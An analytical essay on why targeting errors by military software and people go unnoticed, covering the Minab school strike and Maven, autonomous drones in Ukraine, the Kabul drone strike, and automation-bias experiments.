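The provincial governor put the attack at about 10:45 a.m. A teacher who survived put it at 11:16, and a father told The Washington Post that he was waiting outside the door at about 11:20 when it began. The witnesses' times are more likely, because they roughly agree and the first social media reports appeared shortly after 11:30. According to a Red Crescent doctor, the principal had moved a group of pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and the second missile hit that area. Iran's education ministry counted three hits on the school.

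The reported death toll rose, then fell. On the day of the attack, the governor of Minab announced that 51 pupils were dead, and by the next day the education ministry had counted 149. State media soon gave a total of 168, although some reports said 168 children and 14 adults. By 11 March, American newspapers were citing an Iranian figure of at least 175. On 9 April, after DNA tests, the Minab prosecutor reduced the total to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars (2026) names 157 dead, including 123 children, none older than 13. AP gives Airwars's full range as 157 to 168 dead and 95 to 111 injured.

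The lower end of that range is the most reliable figure. Iran's government used the number 168 in its propaganda and named its negotiating team "Minab 168", so its own prosecutor had no obvious motive to report a smaller number. Airwars also checked the names against independent sources. The totals of 168 and 175 were probably too high because rescuers had to count from remains, and about 40% of the bodies could not be identified at first.

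The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Munitions experts identified a Tomahawk cruise missile in a video of the attack on the base, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. Israel said it had no part in the strike.

### The dispute over the cause

Attention turned to artificial intelligence within days because the US military was using Maven, which contained Anthropic's language model, Claude. Accounts differ on what each system did. According to The Washington Post, Maven suggested targets, supplied exact coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. Military Times reports that Claude did the ranking and drafted legal justifications for each strike. According to The Decoder, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times reports that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps identify points of interest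 for intelligence officers. Albergotti describes it as a tool for scanning and summarising documents.

Part of the disagreement may be over the word "suggest". A program that retrieves and sorts a thousand entries from an existing list has suggested a thousand targets, even though people chose all of them years earlier. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the Minab site was not already on a list, since the United States had been planning for war with Iran for decades. But planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, and the newspaper could not establish whether the school was one of them.

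Albergotti's sources blame the thousands of human analysts who build target lists from satellite pictures and other intelligence. Officials gave The New York Times a similar account in March, saying they had examined whether AI models or other software were at fault and thought it unlikely. The satellite history supports this account, because the classification had been wrong since long before Claude existed. Nothing published so far shows that Claude or Maven's image recognition misidentified the building.

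Later reporting gave software a larger role. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Russian-language summary of a Bloomberg investigation, lists Maven among the causes, alongside outdated data and satellite images. How much Maven contributed depends on what it did with the entry, which the available accounts don't settle. If it only displayed the coordinates, a printed list would have had the same effect. If it gave the site a high rank, or showed it without the warning that the data were old, it made the mistake more likely to go unnoticed.

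There is better evidence that the pace of the campaign contributed. Analysts could have checked this target on any day for ten years. But the plan to attack a thousand targets in 24 hours created a demand for targets, and CNN's sources say that this demand led commanders to bypass the warnings. Software that can process a thousand targets in a day makes such a plan possible, but it doesn't check each one against current satellite imagery. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told The Washington Post that supplying a model with current and accurate data had always been the biggest challenge.

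The building was on the target list because its entry was out of date, and nobody took it off because the work was rushed. As far as anyone can tell, the slogan "humans, not AI" is right about the outdated entry, but it separates human error from machine error in an odd way. People had failed to maintain the data, but a target database is part of the targeting system, so this was a machine error even if no learned model was involved.

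Albergotti also argues that AI would probably have avoided this mistake, since an internet search would have found the school. The Decoder mentions a similar proposal, to automatically compare the target list with public services such as Google Maps. This would be cheap and probably worth doing, but the United States already had the information. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), one of CNN's sources said that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes but the findings never reached the database. Another detector would have helped only if its result had appeared in the target entry and commanders had taken more notice of it than of the existing warnings.

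### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

US forces had made a similar mistake 27 years earlier, long before language models. In May 1999, during the Kosovo war, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had supplied the target after wrongly concluding from outdated maps that the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. According to The New York Times, military planners ordered the strike on the assumption that the CIA had verified the site.

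That year George Tenet, the CIA's director, told a congressional committee that database maintenance was "one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort". But he said it had suffered because the agency's staff were spread thin, and officials could have given almost the same explanation in 2026.

The Belgrade error was a wrong location, because the embassy had never been the arms agency's headquarters. The Minab building had once belonged to the base, and its entry became wrong because no one updated it. An error like Minab's is harder to prevent, since even a thorough check when an analyst creates the entry cannot catch a later change. In both cases, the people who ordered the attack relied on a check that they believed someone else had made.

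### What the military knew, and what it has admitted

The military learned of its mistake far sooner than it learned of most errors in Gaza or Somalia, because pictures of a destroyed school spread around the world within hours. AP's source said the military knew from the start that it had carried out strikes in the area but needed time to verify that a school had been hit. *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster PressTV, says that US officials knew within hours that their forces were responsible. One of CNN's sources said officials knew "within days" how the mistake had happened.

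Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that within a week of the strike, staff had completed the first two stages of the battle damage assessment, which pointed to the United States. At about the same time, on 7 March, Trump told reporters that Iran had done it. The New York Times published the preliminary findings four days later, and the Pentagon opened a formal investigation, as Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported.

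A damage assessment normally has a third stage, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. By early July nobody had ordered it. A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace this stage. That explanation has some merit, since the DIA had supplied the faulty data and would have been reviewing its own work. Cohen's other sources said both could have happened at the same time. One thought the Pentagon was doing "damage control" after a DIA assessment in 2025 contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites.

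Secrecy around the investigation may also have slowed the correction of other entries. According to Cohen's sources, CENTCOM gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews with those involved in the strike, although commanders who were still attacking Iran could have learned from them. By 11 March, US forces had hit 5,500 targets. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, so at least 7,500 attacks came after newspapers reported the preliminary findings. The military brought in more analysts to vet targets, but it hasn't said how many other old entries it checked or how many were wrong.

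The investigating officer, a general from outside CENTCOM, submitted a report in April. On 19 May CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Airwars notes that by June the United States had conceded only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. In July, Trump accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was "possible", but also suggested that images of US missile fragments at the school might be AI-generated. By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility for the 2021 Kabul drone strike in less than a month.

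Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In a letter on 24 July, Kaine asked what formal procedures analysts have for raising concerns about a target, and what happens to the target afterward. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed Bloomberg's reporting that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to keep the nearly finished report closed until at least 3 November, the day of the midterm elections. By early December 2026 there was still no news of the report's publication.

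## Drones in Ukraine that complete an attack without a radio link

When a small attack drone loses its radio link over the front in Ukraine, its own side may get no picture of what it hit. Jamming cuts this link so often that both armies use automatic terminal guidance, software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight without a pilot. Usually a person has already chosen the target. But in July 2026, according to Ukrainian officials and drone experts, a Russian drone that selected its own target killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia.

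### Why pilots lose control near the target

The typical weapon is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft with a camera and an explosive charge that a pilot flies into the target while watching the video. The most detailed account is CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Operators told CSIS that most missions with cheap FPV drones succeed only 10 to 15% of the time. Even highly skilled pilots typically succeed only 30 to 50% of the time.

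A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands with strong signals on the same frequencies. Portable Russian jammers protect valuable equipment within about 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses control just before the drone reaches its target. At 100 kilometres per hour, a drone takes about 11 seconds to cross 300 metres. Hills and buildings also block the signal, and Ukrainian jammers sometimes disrupt Ukrainian drones. Even a working link can lag by two or three seconds. In that time, a truck travelling at 60 kilometres per hour moves 33 to 50 metres.

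The VGI-9 is one of the most widely used guidance systems. The pilot flies to the area, finds the target in an enlarged part of the picture and switches on the lock. The onboard computer then steers to the selected point without further commands, although the pilot can make small corrections while the link lasts. A module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs $50 to $100. One algorithm follows the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. In combat, systems like these can lock on from an average of 1 kilometre away, well outside a portable jammer's range.

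### Following a target and selecting one

Under the UN group's definition, a drone is an autonomous weapon if it finds a truck on its own, but not if it follows one its pilot picked out.

There is plenty of evidence that both sides use software to follow chosen targets, though this was rare at first. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that of the nearly 2 million drones Kyiv contracted for in 2024, only 10,000, or about half a percent, definitely used AI guidance. According to the Institute for the Study of War, cited in Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*, neither side was yet using AI drones at scale in mid-2025. In November, a pilot told Reuters (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025) that a strike 20 kilometres away would have been impossible without AI guidance. Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026)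 still describes pilots flying by hand until the last stretch of the flight.

Reports of drones "deciding" to attack often describe a narrower decision than choosing a target. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* relays a Wall Street Journal account of three drones that decided among themselves when to strike a Russian position, which people had apparently chosen.

The evidence that drones have selected targets without a person is much weaker. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said in June 2026 that ten drones had hunted for targets by themselves near Chasiv Yar two years earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) treats this as compelling evidence, but it is one developer's account, and the Ukrainian government has not officially confirmed it. Ukraine has also tested self-targeting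 systems in Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. No deaths from those tests had been reported as of August 2026.

After an attack, it can be hard to establish whether a pilot was in control, because the same drone may work both ways. *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (LB.ua, 2026) describes Bumblebee drones that help to pick a particular target out of a library, lock on to it and attack with or without a pilot. If investigators found the remains of such a drone, they couldn't tell from the hardware alone whether a person had approved the target.

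### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case of a drone selecting its own target is the Russian attack of 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that operators had programmed a Molniya drone to fly to a particular petrol station and then find its exact target by itself. The target was most likely propane tanks, which the drone's developers had trained it to recognise. The drone hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

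Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The minicomputer in the fatal drone was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could see the terrain images it used for navigation and the code listing its target types.

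All of this comes from one side in the war. Reporters saw the remains of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the modules in the reporters' photographs were its own, but the published report doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The missing antennas are still strong evidence that no pilot chose the final target, since a pilot would have needed a radio link. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said the attack would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

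The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that people chose a civilian petrol station as the target, and that the known failure was that the drone did not get round a building. The deaths therefore don't show that the software misidentified anything. Perfect guidance would have taken the drone to the propane tanks, where the explosion might have killed more people. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, said the drone's makers had trained it in virtual reality. A simulation can leave out obstacles found in a real street, though nobody has shown that this caused the crash.

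### What the launching side can learn

With a working link, a pilot watches the target on video until impact. A pilot who realises in the last second that the army truck is a bus may be too late to turn the drone away, but can still report the mistake. Automatic guidance is used so that a drone can finish its attack when jamming cuts the link. If the video is lost 300 metres from the target, nobody sees the final approach, and the explosion usually destroys the camera and the computer, along with any evidence of a guidance error.

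The surviving videos are a biased sample because they come mainly from attacks with little jamming. A developer who judges the software by them learns least about how it performs under heavy jamming, which it was built to handle.

In Kokhanovskyy's test, nobody had a video link even at the start, and he said there was "no connection to the drone at all." His side later sent piloted drones to look, and concluded that the ten test drones had killed "a couple of soldiers" and hit a truck. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that drones with little or no data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds, making it hard to review an attack or check whether it was lawful.

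Operators don't always lose all sight of the attack. Reconnaissance drones often track targets for Ukrainian strike drones, and one that stays outside a portable jammer's range can film the explosion. The footage may show which vehicle burned, but not who was in it or why the software steered the drone there. Pilots also control some drones through fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming doesn't affect, so they can keep receiving video until impact. Cables are therefore an alternative to autonomy for dealing with jamming, though they limit how far and how freely a drone can fly.

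The wreckage in Zaporizhzhia fell into Ukrainian hands, so Ukrainian experts could examine the drone's code. Its Russian makers may have had to learn from newspapers, seven weeks later, that it had hit a wall. After a future attack, even the enemy may be unable to investigate. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies encrypt their software to keep Russia from copying it. This is sensible in a war, but it would also stop outside investigators from reading a list of target types.

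### Hit rates, but no error rates

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. These figures come from interviews, partly with companies that sell the systems, and not from a controlled trial. They are consistent with the study's finding that one or two drones can now do the work of eight or nine. At a success rate of 12%, an attacker needs about eight drones per hit on average, and at 75% about 1.3. For a highly skilled pilot who already succeeds 30–50% of the time, the success rate would rise by a smaller factor, between 1.4 and 2.7.

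A hit here means that the drone reached the selected target, or came within what operators call a "reasonable" radius of it, even if the target was the wrong one. A drone that tracks and strikes the wrong van therefore counts as a success.

There is no reliable public figure for how often drones in this war attack the wrong person or object. There is also no well-documented case of investigators tracing a wrongful strike there to a guidance program's misidentification. Because these attacks leave so little evidence, the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that such strikes have been rare.

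ZIR System says its software locks on from 1 kilometre away and strikes with a precision of about 90 centimetres. It can recognise infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks, but the label "minivan" doesn't show whether soldiers or a family are inside. WhoWhatWhy describes a system that can distinguish a truck, a decoy and a tank. CSIS cautions that target recognition in general works well in controlled settings but less well amid decoys, fog, snow or dense buildings. As in the Air Force test, distribution shift can make accuracy on familiar pictures a poor predictor of accuracy in the next battle.

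The Molfar Intelligence Institute (2026), in *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, argues that even a hypothetical 25% error rate would not matter to an attacker with enough cheap weapons. The argument holds only for misses, such as drones that land in empty fields, because the attacker can send more. If the errors instead kill the wrong people, sending more drones adds to those deaths.

### One fault in thousands of drones

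A second drone running the same model is no check on the first, because both will normally give the same answer to the same picture, whereas two pilots may disagree about a blurred shape.

Manufacturers design guidance modules to fit many kinds of drone. The Fourth Law told CSIS that dozens of manufacturers had integrated its module, and Molfar reports that Russia uses a navigation module called Susanin in the Geran-4, the Geran-5 and the Molniya. The same fault can therefore appear in weapons that look unrelated. Suppose 10,000 drones share a model that mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle in one attack out of 200. That makes 50 wrong targets, but if 100 units use equal numbers of the drones, there is on average only one mistake for every two units, and each looks like bad luck until somebody combines the units' reports.

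Shared software also has the advantage that once engineers find a fault, one correction works in every copy, whereas no army can retrain thousands of pilots overnight. Ukrainian companies use small models so that they can retrain them quickly. But somebody still has to load the new version onto every module, including those already in crates near the front, and the corrected Patriot software took ten days to reach a single battery at Dhahran. Frequent retraining against new camouflage can also introduce new errors, and it makes experience with older versions less relevant.

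A unit that knows of a fault can keep its remaining drones on the ground, but it may be unable to stop those already in the air. CSIS says that operators can override automatic functions, but only with a link. A drone that locks on from 1 kilometre at 100 kilometres per hour flies for another 36 seconds, long enough for a bus to pull up beside the target. The Molniya drones without antennas could not be recalled after launch, and Russia sent them in waves, so a second group could be on its way before anyone knew what the first had hit. Only a preprogrammed limit, such as a boundary or a maximum flight time, could have stopped them.

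### The case for automatic guidance

Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and its drone pilots are tired, under stress and prime targets themselves. Automatic guidance lets them hit more targets with fewer drones, and new operators can learn to use it in 30 minutes to a day. Some experts quoted by Kramer argue that future weapons should be required to carry AI, because an ordinary shell or unguided bomb has no means of checking what is below it.

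This argument is strong for drones guided towards a target that a person chose. A manually flown drone that loses its link can crash anywhere, so keeping it on course may spare bystanders. The argument is weaker for drones that select their own targets, because they can accurately hit an object that no person has looked at, whereas a shell at least falls near a point that somebody chose.

When an operator makes the strike decision, a person still looks at the target, and this has been the usual practice in Ukraine. Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, although officials said in June 2026 that they were discussing more flexible rules with defence companies. Valle writes that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily.

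The operator's decision depends on the quality of the drone's video. Many FPV drones still use cheap, low-resolution analogue video, and the pilot may have to approve the target from a kilometre away. Human approval may also become less common. Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reports President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

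## Why machine errors can stay hidden longer than human errors

A drone that destroys its own camera leaves little evidence of a mistake. In most of the earlier cases, though, somebody noticed the fault, but the system stayed in use.

| Case | Where the fault sat | How long it lasted | Who first noticed | What hid it | Longest part of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot at Dhahran, 1991 | Code | At least six months | Israeli units with data recorders | A battery that missed a Scud looked like one holding its fire | Noticing |
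| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Code | Years | Army testers | Developers expected crews to catch wrong classifications | Fixing |
| Air Force test and Maven | Learned model | Unknown | Testers who had the right answers | Stated confidence stayed at 90% | Unknown |
| Lavender | Learned model, training labels and phone data | From October 2023, with no known correction | Intelligence staff who checked a sample | Officers hardly examined individual names (the IDF disputes this) | Fixing |
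| School in Minab | Data | About ten years | An analyst in 2019 | The analyst's tool had no link to the target database | Reporting |
| Drones in Ukraine | Guidance software | Unknown | Ukrainian experts with wreckage | Lost video and destroyed computers | Unknown, probably noticing |

The durations have different starting points, so they can't be ranked. In the 2003, Lavender and Minab cases, people inside the armed forces had already found the problem. It persisted because their finding didn't reach anyone who would act on it, or because the people in charge decided to accept it. Even without a ranking, the last column fits poorly with the usual explanation that machine errors stay hidden because nobody can see inside the machine. If that were the main reason, noticing should take longest, and this is clearly true only at Dhahran.

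### The Kabul drone strike of August 2021

It is easier to judge whether human errors surface faster by looking at a strike in which people did nearly all the interpreting. On 29 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation.

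The military's timeline comes from CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021), the transcript of the briefing at which McKenzie admitted the mistake. Three days before the strike, an attack at the airport had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians. Over 36 hours, commanders then received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about further threats, in which a white Corolla came up repeatedly. At 8:52 a.m. on the 29th, a white Corolla stopped at a compound that analysts had linked to the Afghan branch of Islamic State. Drones followed it for eight hours while men loaded and unloaded bags and jugs. Analysts thought the cargo was explosives, but newspaper investigations summarised in Michigan Public's *Reports* (2021) found that it was water.

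*‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports the findings of the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, who interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part in the operation. He blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. For example, when the men in the Corolla exchanged a computer bag, the team took notice because the airport attack had involved one. Video from two minutes before the launch shows a child at the compound.

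Within three hours of the strike, military analysts believed it had killed three children, according to documents described in Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. But officials kept defending the choice of target. On 1 September General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking US officer, called the attack a "righteous strike". By 11 September The New York Times and The Washington Post had published investigations that contradicted him. McKenzie admitted the error on 17 September, 19 days after the attack, and said his inquiry had used some of the Times's material.

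Nineteen days is fast, but conditions for discovery were unusually good because the strike happened in a capital city, where reporters could visit the house and speak to the driver's employer. Airwars responded to the apology by calling for a review of hundreds of other events in which US forces had probably killed civilians. Human error can evidently stay hidden for years too. Later in the year of the strike, The New York Times reported that the military had hidden a 2019 bombing in Syria that killed dozens of civilians. People who had worked with the secret unit that ordered the bombing said it often sidestepped the procedures meant to protect civilians.

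The 19 days also cover only the time from the strike to the admission, while Minab's ten years start when the database entry became wrong. If both counts start at the strike, Minab still looks worse, because more than six months later the Pentagon had not published its inquiry. Software had little to do with the delay after the strike, since officials reportedly knew within days how the mistake had happened.

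### Four claims about machine errors

Machine errors may be harder to find because every copy of a program repeats them, while people vary. The clock error affected every Patriot that ran long enough, whereas in Kabul a different team might have asked what was in the jugs. But a shared fault gives more people a chance to find it, and Israeli units found the clock error two weeks before the deaths at Dhahran. Users may have to combine their reports first, though, as with the drones in Ukraine. Repetition made no difference at Minab, because the fault was in a single entry. People with the same training and procedures also repeat mistakes, and The New York Times' *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021) describes such patterns across the American air wars.

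Individual machine errors are also said to look more plausible than human ones. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, note that AI errors now often take the form of "plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures". The 90% confidence scores in the Air Force test fit this description, but Maven's flickering boxes didn't, and operators switched the software off. Human errors can look plausible too, as the Kabul team's mistake did to trained people for eight hours. But that mistake rested on claims about a man, a car and its cargo, and reporters could check each one. A wrong score from a system like Lavender comes without such claims, so a reporter or relative has nothing specific to disprove.

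The claim that machines can't explain themselves is true of only some of these systems. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) say a system can be opaque in practice, because it has too many connections for anyone to trace, or in principle, because nobody knows what its internal patterns mean. They argue that almost any model trained on large datasets is opaque in both ways. But investigators could read the Patriot's criteria, and anyone with access could read the Minab entry.

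People can answer questions about their mistakes. Said's interviews explained why a computer bag seemed sinister, which no one could have learned from a log of the drone's flight. But the team members interviewed had "truly believed" that they were stopping an attack, so they could explain their mistake only after other people had shown that it was one. Witnesses therefore help more with finding the cause of a known error than with noticing the error.

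The last claim, that operators get the blame for machine errors, fits the evidence best. In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding writes that military operators usually staff the boards of inquiry and want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The 153-page official report refers to the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, which developed the ship's Aegis combat system. After the destroyer John S. McCain hit a tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers. Other investigations found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering had made the crew's errors more likely.

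An inquiry that blames the operator can end while the fault remains in the machine. After Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, Army researchers set out to study how alert the crews were, and ended up warning against blaming them too much.

Blame can also fall too heavily on the machine. In September 2026, a newsletter by Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, named only AI as a cause in its headline, although the Bloomberg findings it relayed also listed flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts. Such a headline draws attention away from the people who let the entry go out of date.

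### Experiments on automation bias

If operators reliably caught wrong outputs, few faults would stay hidden for long. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested how well future officers catch them, in an online experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same tasks in 2022.

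Each participant judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They completed five practice rounds, then ten test rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, participants then received advice that supposedly came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. They also varied whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

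Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier trials, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 such trials (3.9%), and members of the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). Only about half of these trials contained wrong advice, and in those the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

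The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who can recognise the aircraft has more reason to ignore bad advice. The gap remained after adjustment for practice scores, so skill probably doesn't explain all of it. But the study can't show that West Point's training caused the difference.

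The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That seems too high, because the advice was correct in only half the trials, so people would have had to reject it about nine times out of ten. The study counted advice as followed only if participants changed their answer, so the 45% seems to include people who were right from the start. The 8.3% and 18.2% figures probably understate how often wrong advice overturned a right answer, because some participants were already wrong.

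Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they believed the source had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they believed testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, and in general it is sensible. But a system with a good test record can still have a serious latent fault, and the record will make people less likely to question it. Similarly, a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in the study, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

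In an earlier paper based on the full 2022 survey of 9,000 adults, Horowitz and Kahn found that automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. This suggests that a short introduction to AI might make operators worse at catching its errors before more training makes them better.

These experiments are very unlike combat. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and earned the cadets a few bonus marks, and nobody would die if the cadets were wrong. It also couldn't test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, as happened with the crew at Dhahran.

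### Why a person's approval may not expose an error

The researchers excluded the harder rounds from their measure of automation bias because one feature of the aircraft was completely hidden in those rounds, so nobody could check the advice by eye. Many military approvals resemble those rounds. An officer who hears a man's voice on a phone can't tell whether the man is a militant, however sceptical the officer is.

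Wood and Rebera give an example in which approval does work. An opaque program flags an unarmed man as a threat, but a guard looks at the video, sees that he has no weapon and does nothing. The guard doesn't need to understand the program, because the video shows whether it was right. At Minab, a current satellite picture could have provided the same check. A reviewer who saw only the old entry would learn nothing new by approving it repeatedly.

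The person also needs enough time and permission to refuse. The Lavender evidence on this is disputed. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post article, Kahn and colleagues say in a footnote that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide on a strike were "likely incorrect", and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. The article is thin support for rejecting an officer's direct account of spending 20 seconds on each name. Both descriptions could be true, because the officer who approves the names has little left to decide if commanders have already accepted a confidence level. Kahn and colleagues also point out that procedures can require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies, in which case the fault lies with senior officers rather than the operator's psychology.

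Adding more people doesn't help much if they all start from the same belief. The Kabul strike involved many analysts and up to six drones. The drone teams could pass on extra context only through a chat window, and the strike cell interpreted what it saw in light of the original suspicion.

An officer's approval can make a fault in the program harder to find later. Once an officer has confirmed a target, the file contains a human decision, and an investigator will naturally ask why the officer made it, treating the program's output as one of several things the officer considered. If nobody records how often officers reject the program's suggestions, or why, the people who could correct the program won't learn of their doubts.

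### The case that machine errors are easier to find

There is a good argument that human errors can stay hidden longer than machine errors. Engineers can record what a program received and what it did, run it again and send a correction to every copy. They can't do this with people, whose biases may last for decades.

Records from the Vincennes helped investigators identify a human error. Crew members reported that the airliner was descending towards the ship like an attacking fighter, but Aegis had supplied correct data showing that it was climbing. Without that data, investigators would have had only the crew's account, which the crew sincerely believed.

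The best evidence that software faults can be corrected quickly comes from Kabul, during the same weeks as the drone strike. The US Air Force was scheduling evacuation flights with a planning tool from its own software unit, Kessel Run. The tool began to have trouble loading when the number of flights grew far beyond what it could handle. According to Ding, engineers made several fixes within 12 hours, using feedback from the people who ran the air operations centre. More than 120,000 people left on the airlift. The inspector general's main remedy for the drone strike, by contrast, was a procedure to reduce confirmation bias, which cannot be put in place so quickly. He called the strike "very unique" and warned against drawing wider conclusions from it. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argued that his own account raised profound questions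 about the methods of the whole drone programme. If so, the underlying human fault existed long before the strike and remained after the apology.

But Kessel Run had several advantages that targeting software often lacks. The failure was obvious because the program wouldn't load, whereas a program that wrongly lists a family's house as a military target keeps running normally. Kessel Run's users also wanted the problem fixed and could reach the engineers, who could test changes before releasing them.

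A replay also shows only what the program did, so someone has to know the correct answer from another source to recognize an error. Replaying the Minab case would show a building listed as military and missiles sent to its coordinates, with no sign of an error. The Air Force's testers had the correct answers to check against, which the officers using Lavender mostly lacked.

Investigators also need records of what the machine did. American commanders in the Gulf left their data recorders switched off, though engineers could still work out that fault from the arithmetic. With learned models, investigators need the exact version that was running at the time. Wood and Rebera warn that developers may replace a model within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed it, and that some systems may rewrite their own code during operation.

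Recording the evidence makes errors easier to find later, whether a person or a program interpreted it. For example, investigators went back to the drone video from Kabul and found the child whom the team had missed.

Machine errors are therefore probably easier to deal with than human ones when a failure is visible or someone knows the right answer, the inputs and the version are on file, and whoever finds the fault can get it changed. Of the six cases, the Air Force test met all of these conditions, but nobody was at risk in it. In the other five, the conditions were not all met before people died.

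### Normal accidents and Ding's account

Researchers disagree about why such faults exist. In his normal accident theory, set out in 1984, the sociologist Charles Perrow attributed them to the structure of the system. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled one, each event quickly triggers the next, leaving little time to intervene. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable because tight coupling requires central control, complexity requires decisions by people on the spot, and no organisation can fully provide both. A rival school studies "high reliability organisations", such as the US Navy's aircraft carriers, and argues that training, respect for expertise and a habit of learning from mistakes can prevent most accidents.

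Ding objects that both schools begin too late, when the system is already in use. He attributes much of the problem to how the military buys and develops software. Under the traditional "waterfall" method, officials settle the requirements, and contractors then design, build and test the system in that order. The people who will use it have little say until the end, when changes are expensive. According to Ding, this leads to confusing displays, faults that an early user would have spotted, and known faults that are too expensive to fix.

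Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer on Aegis who had served in the Vietnam War, pushed for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, but he lost the argument. Operators had to compare altitude readings and work out the change themselves during combat. Jaffe recalled that the Navy gave its feedback on the software requirements in one meeting of a few hours.

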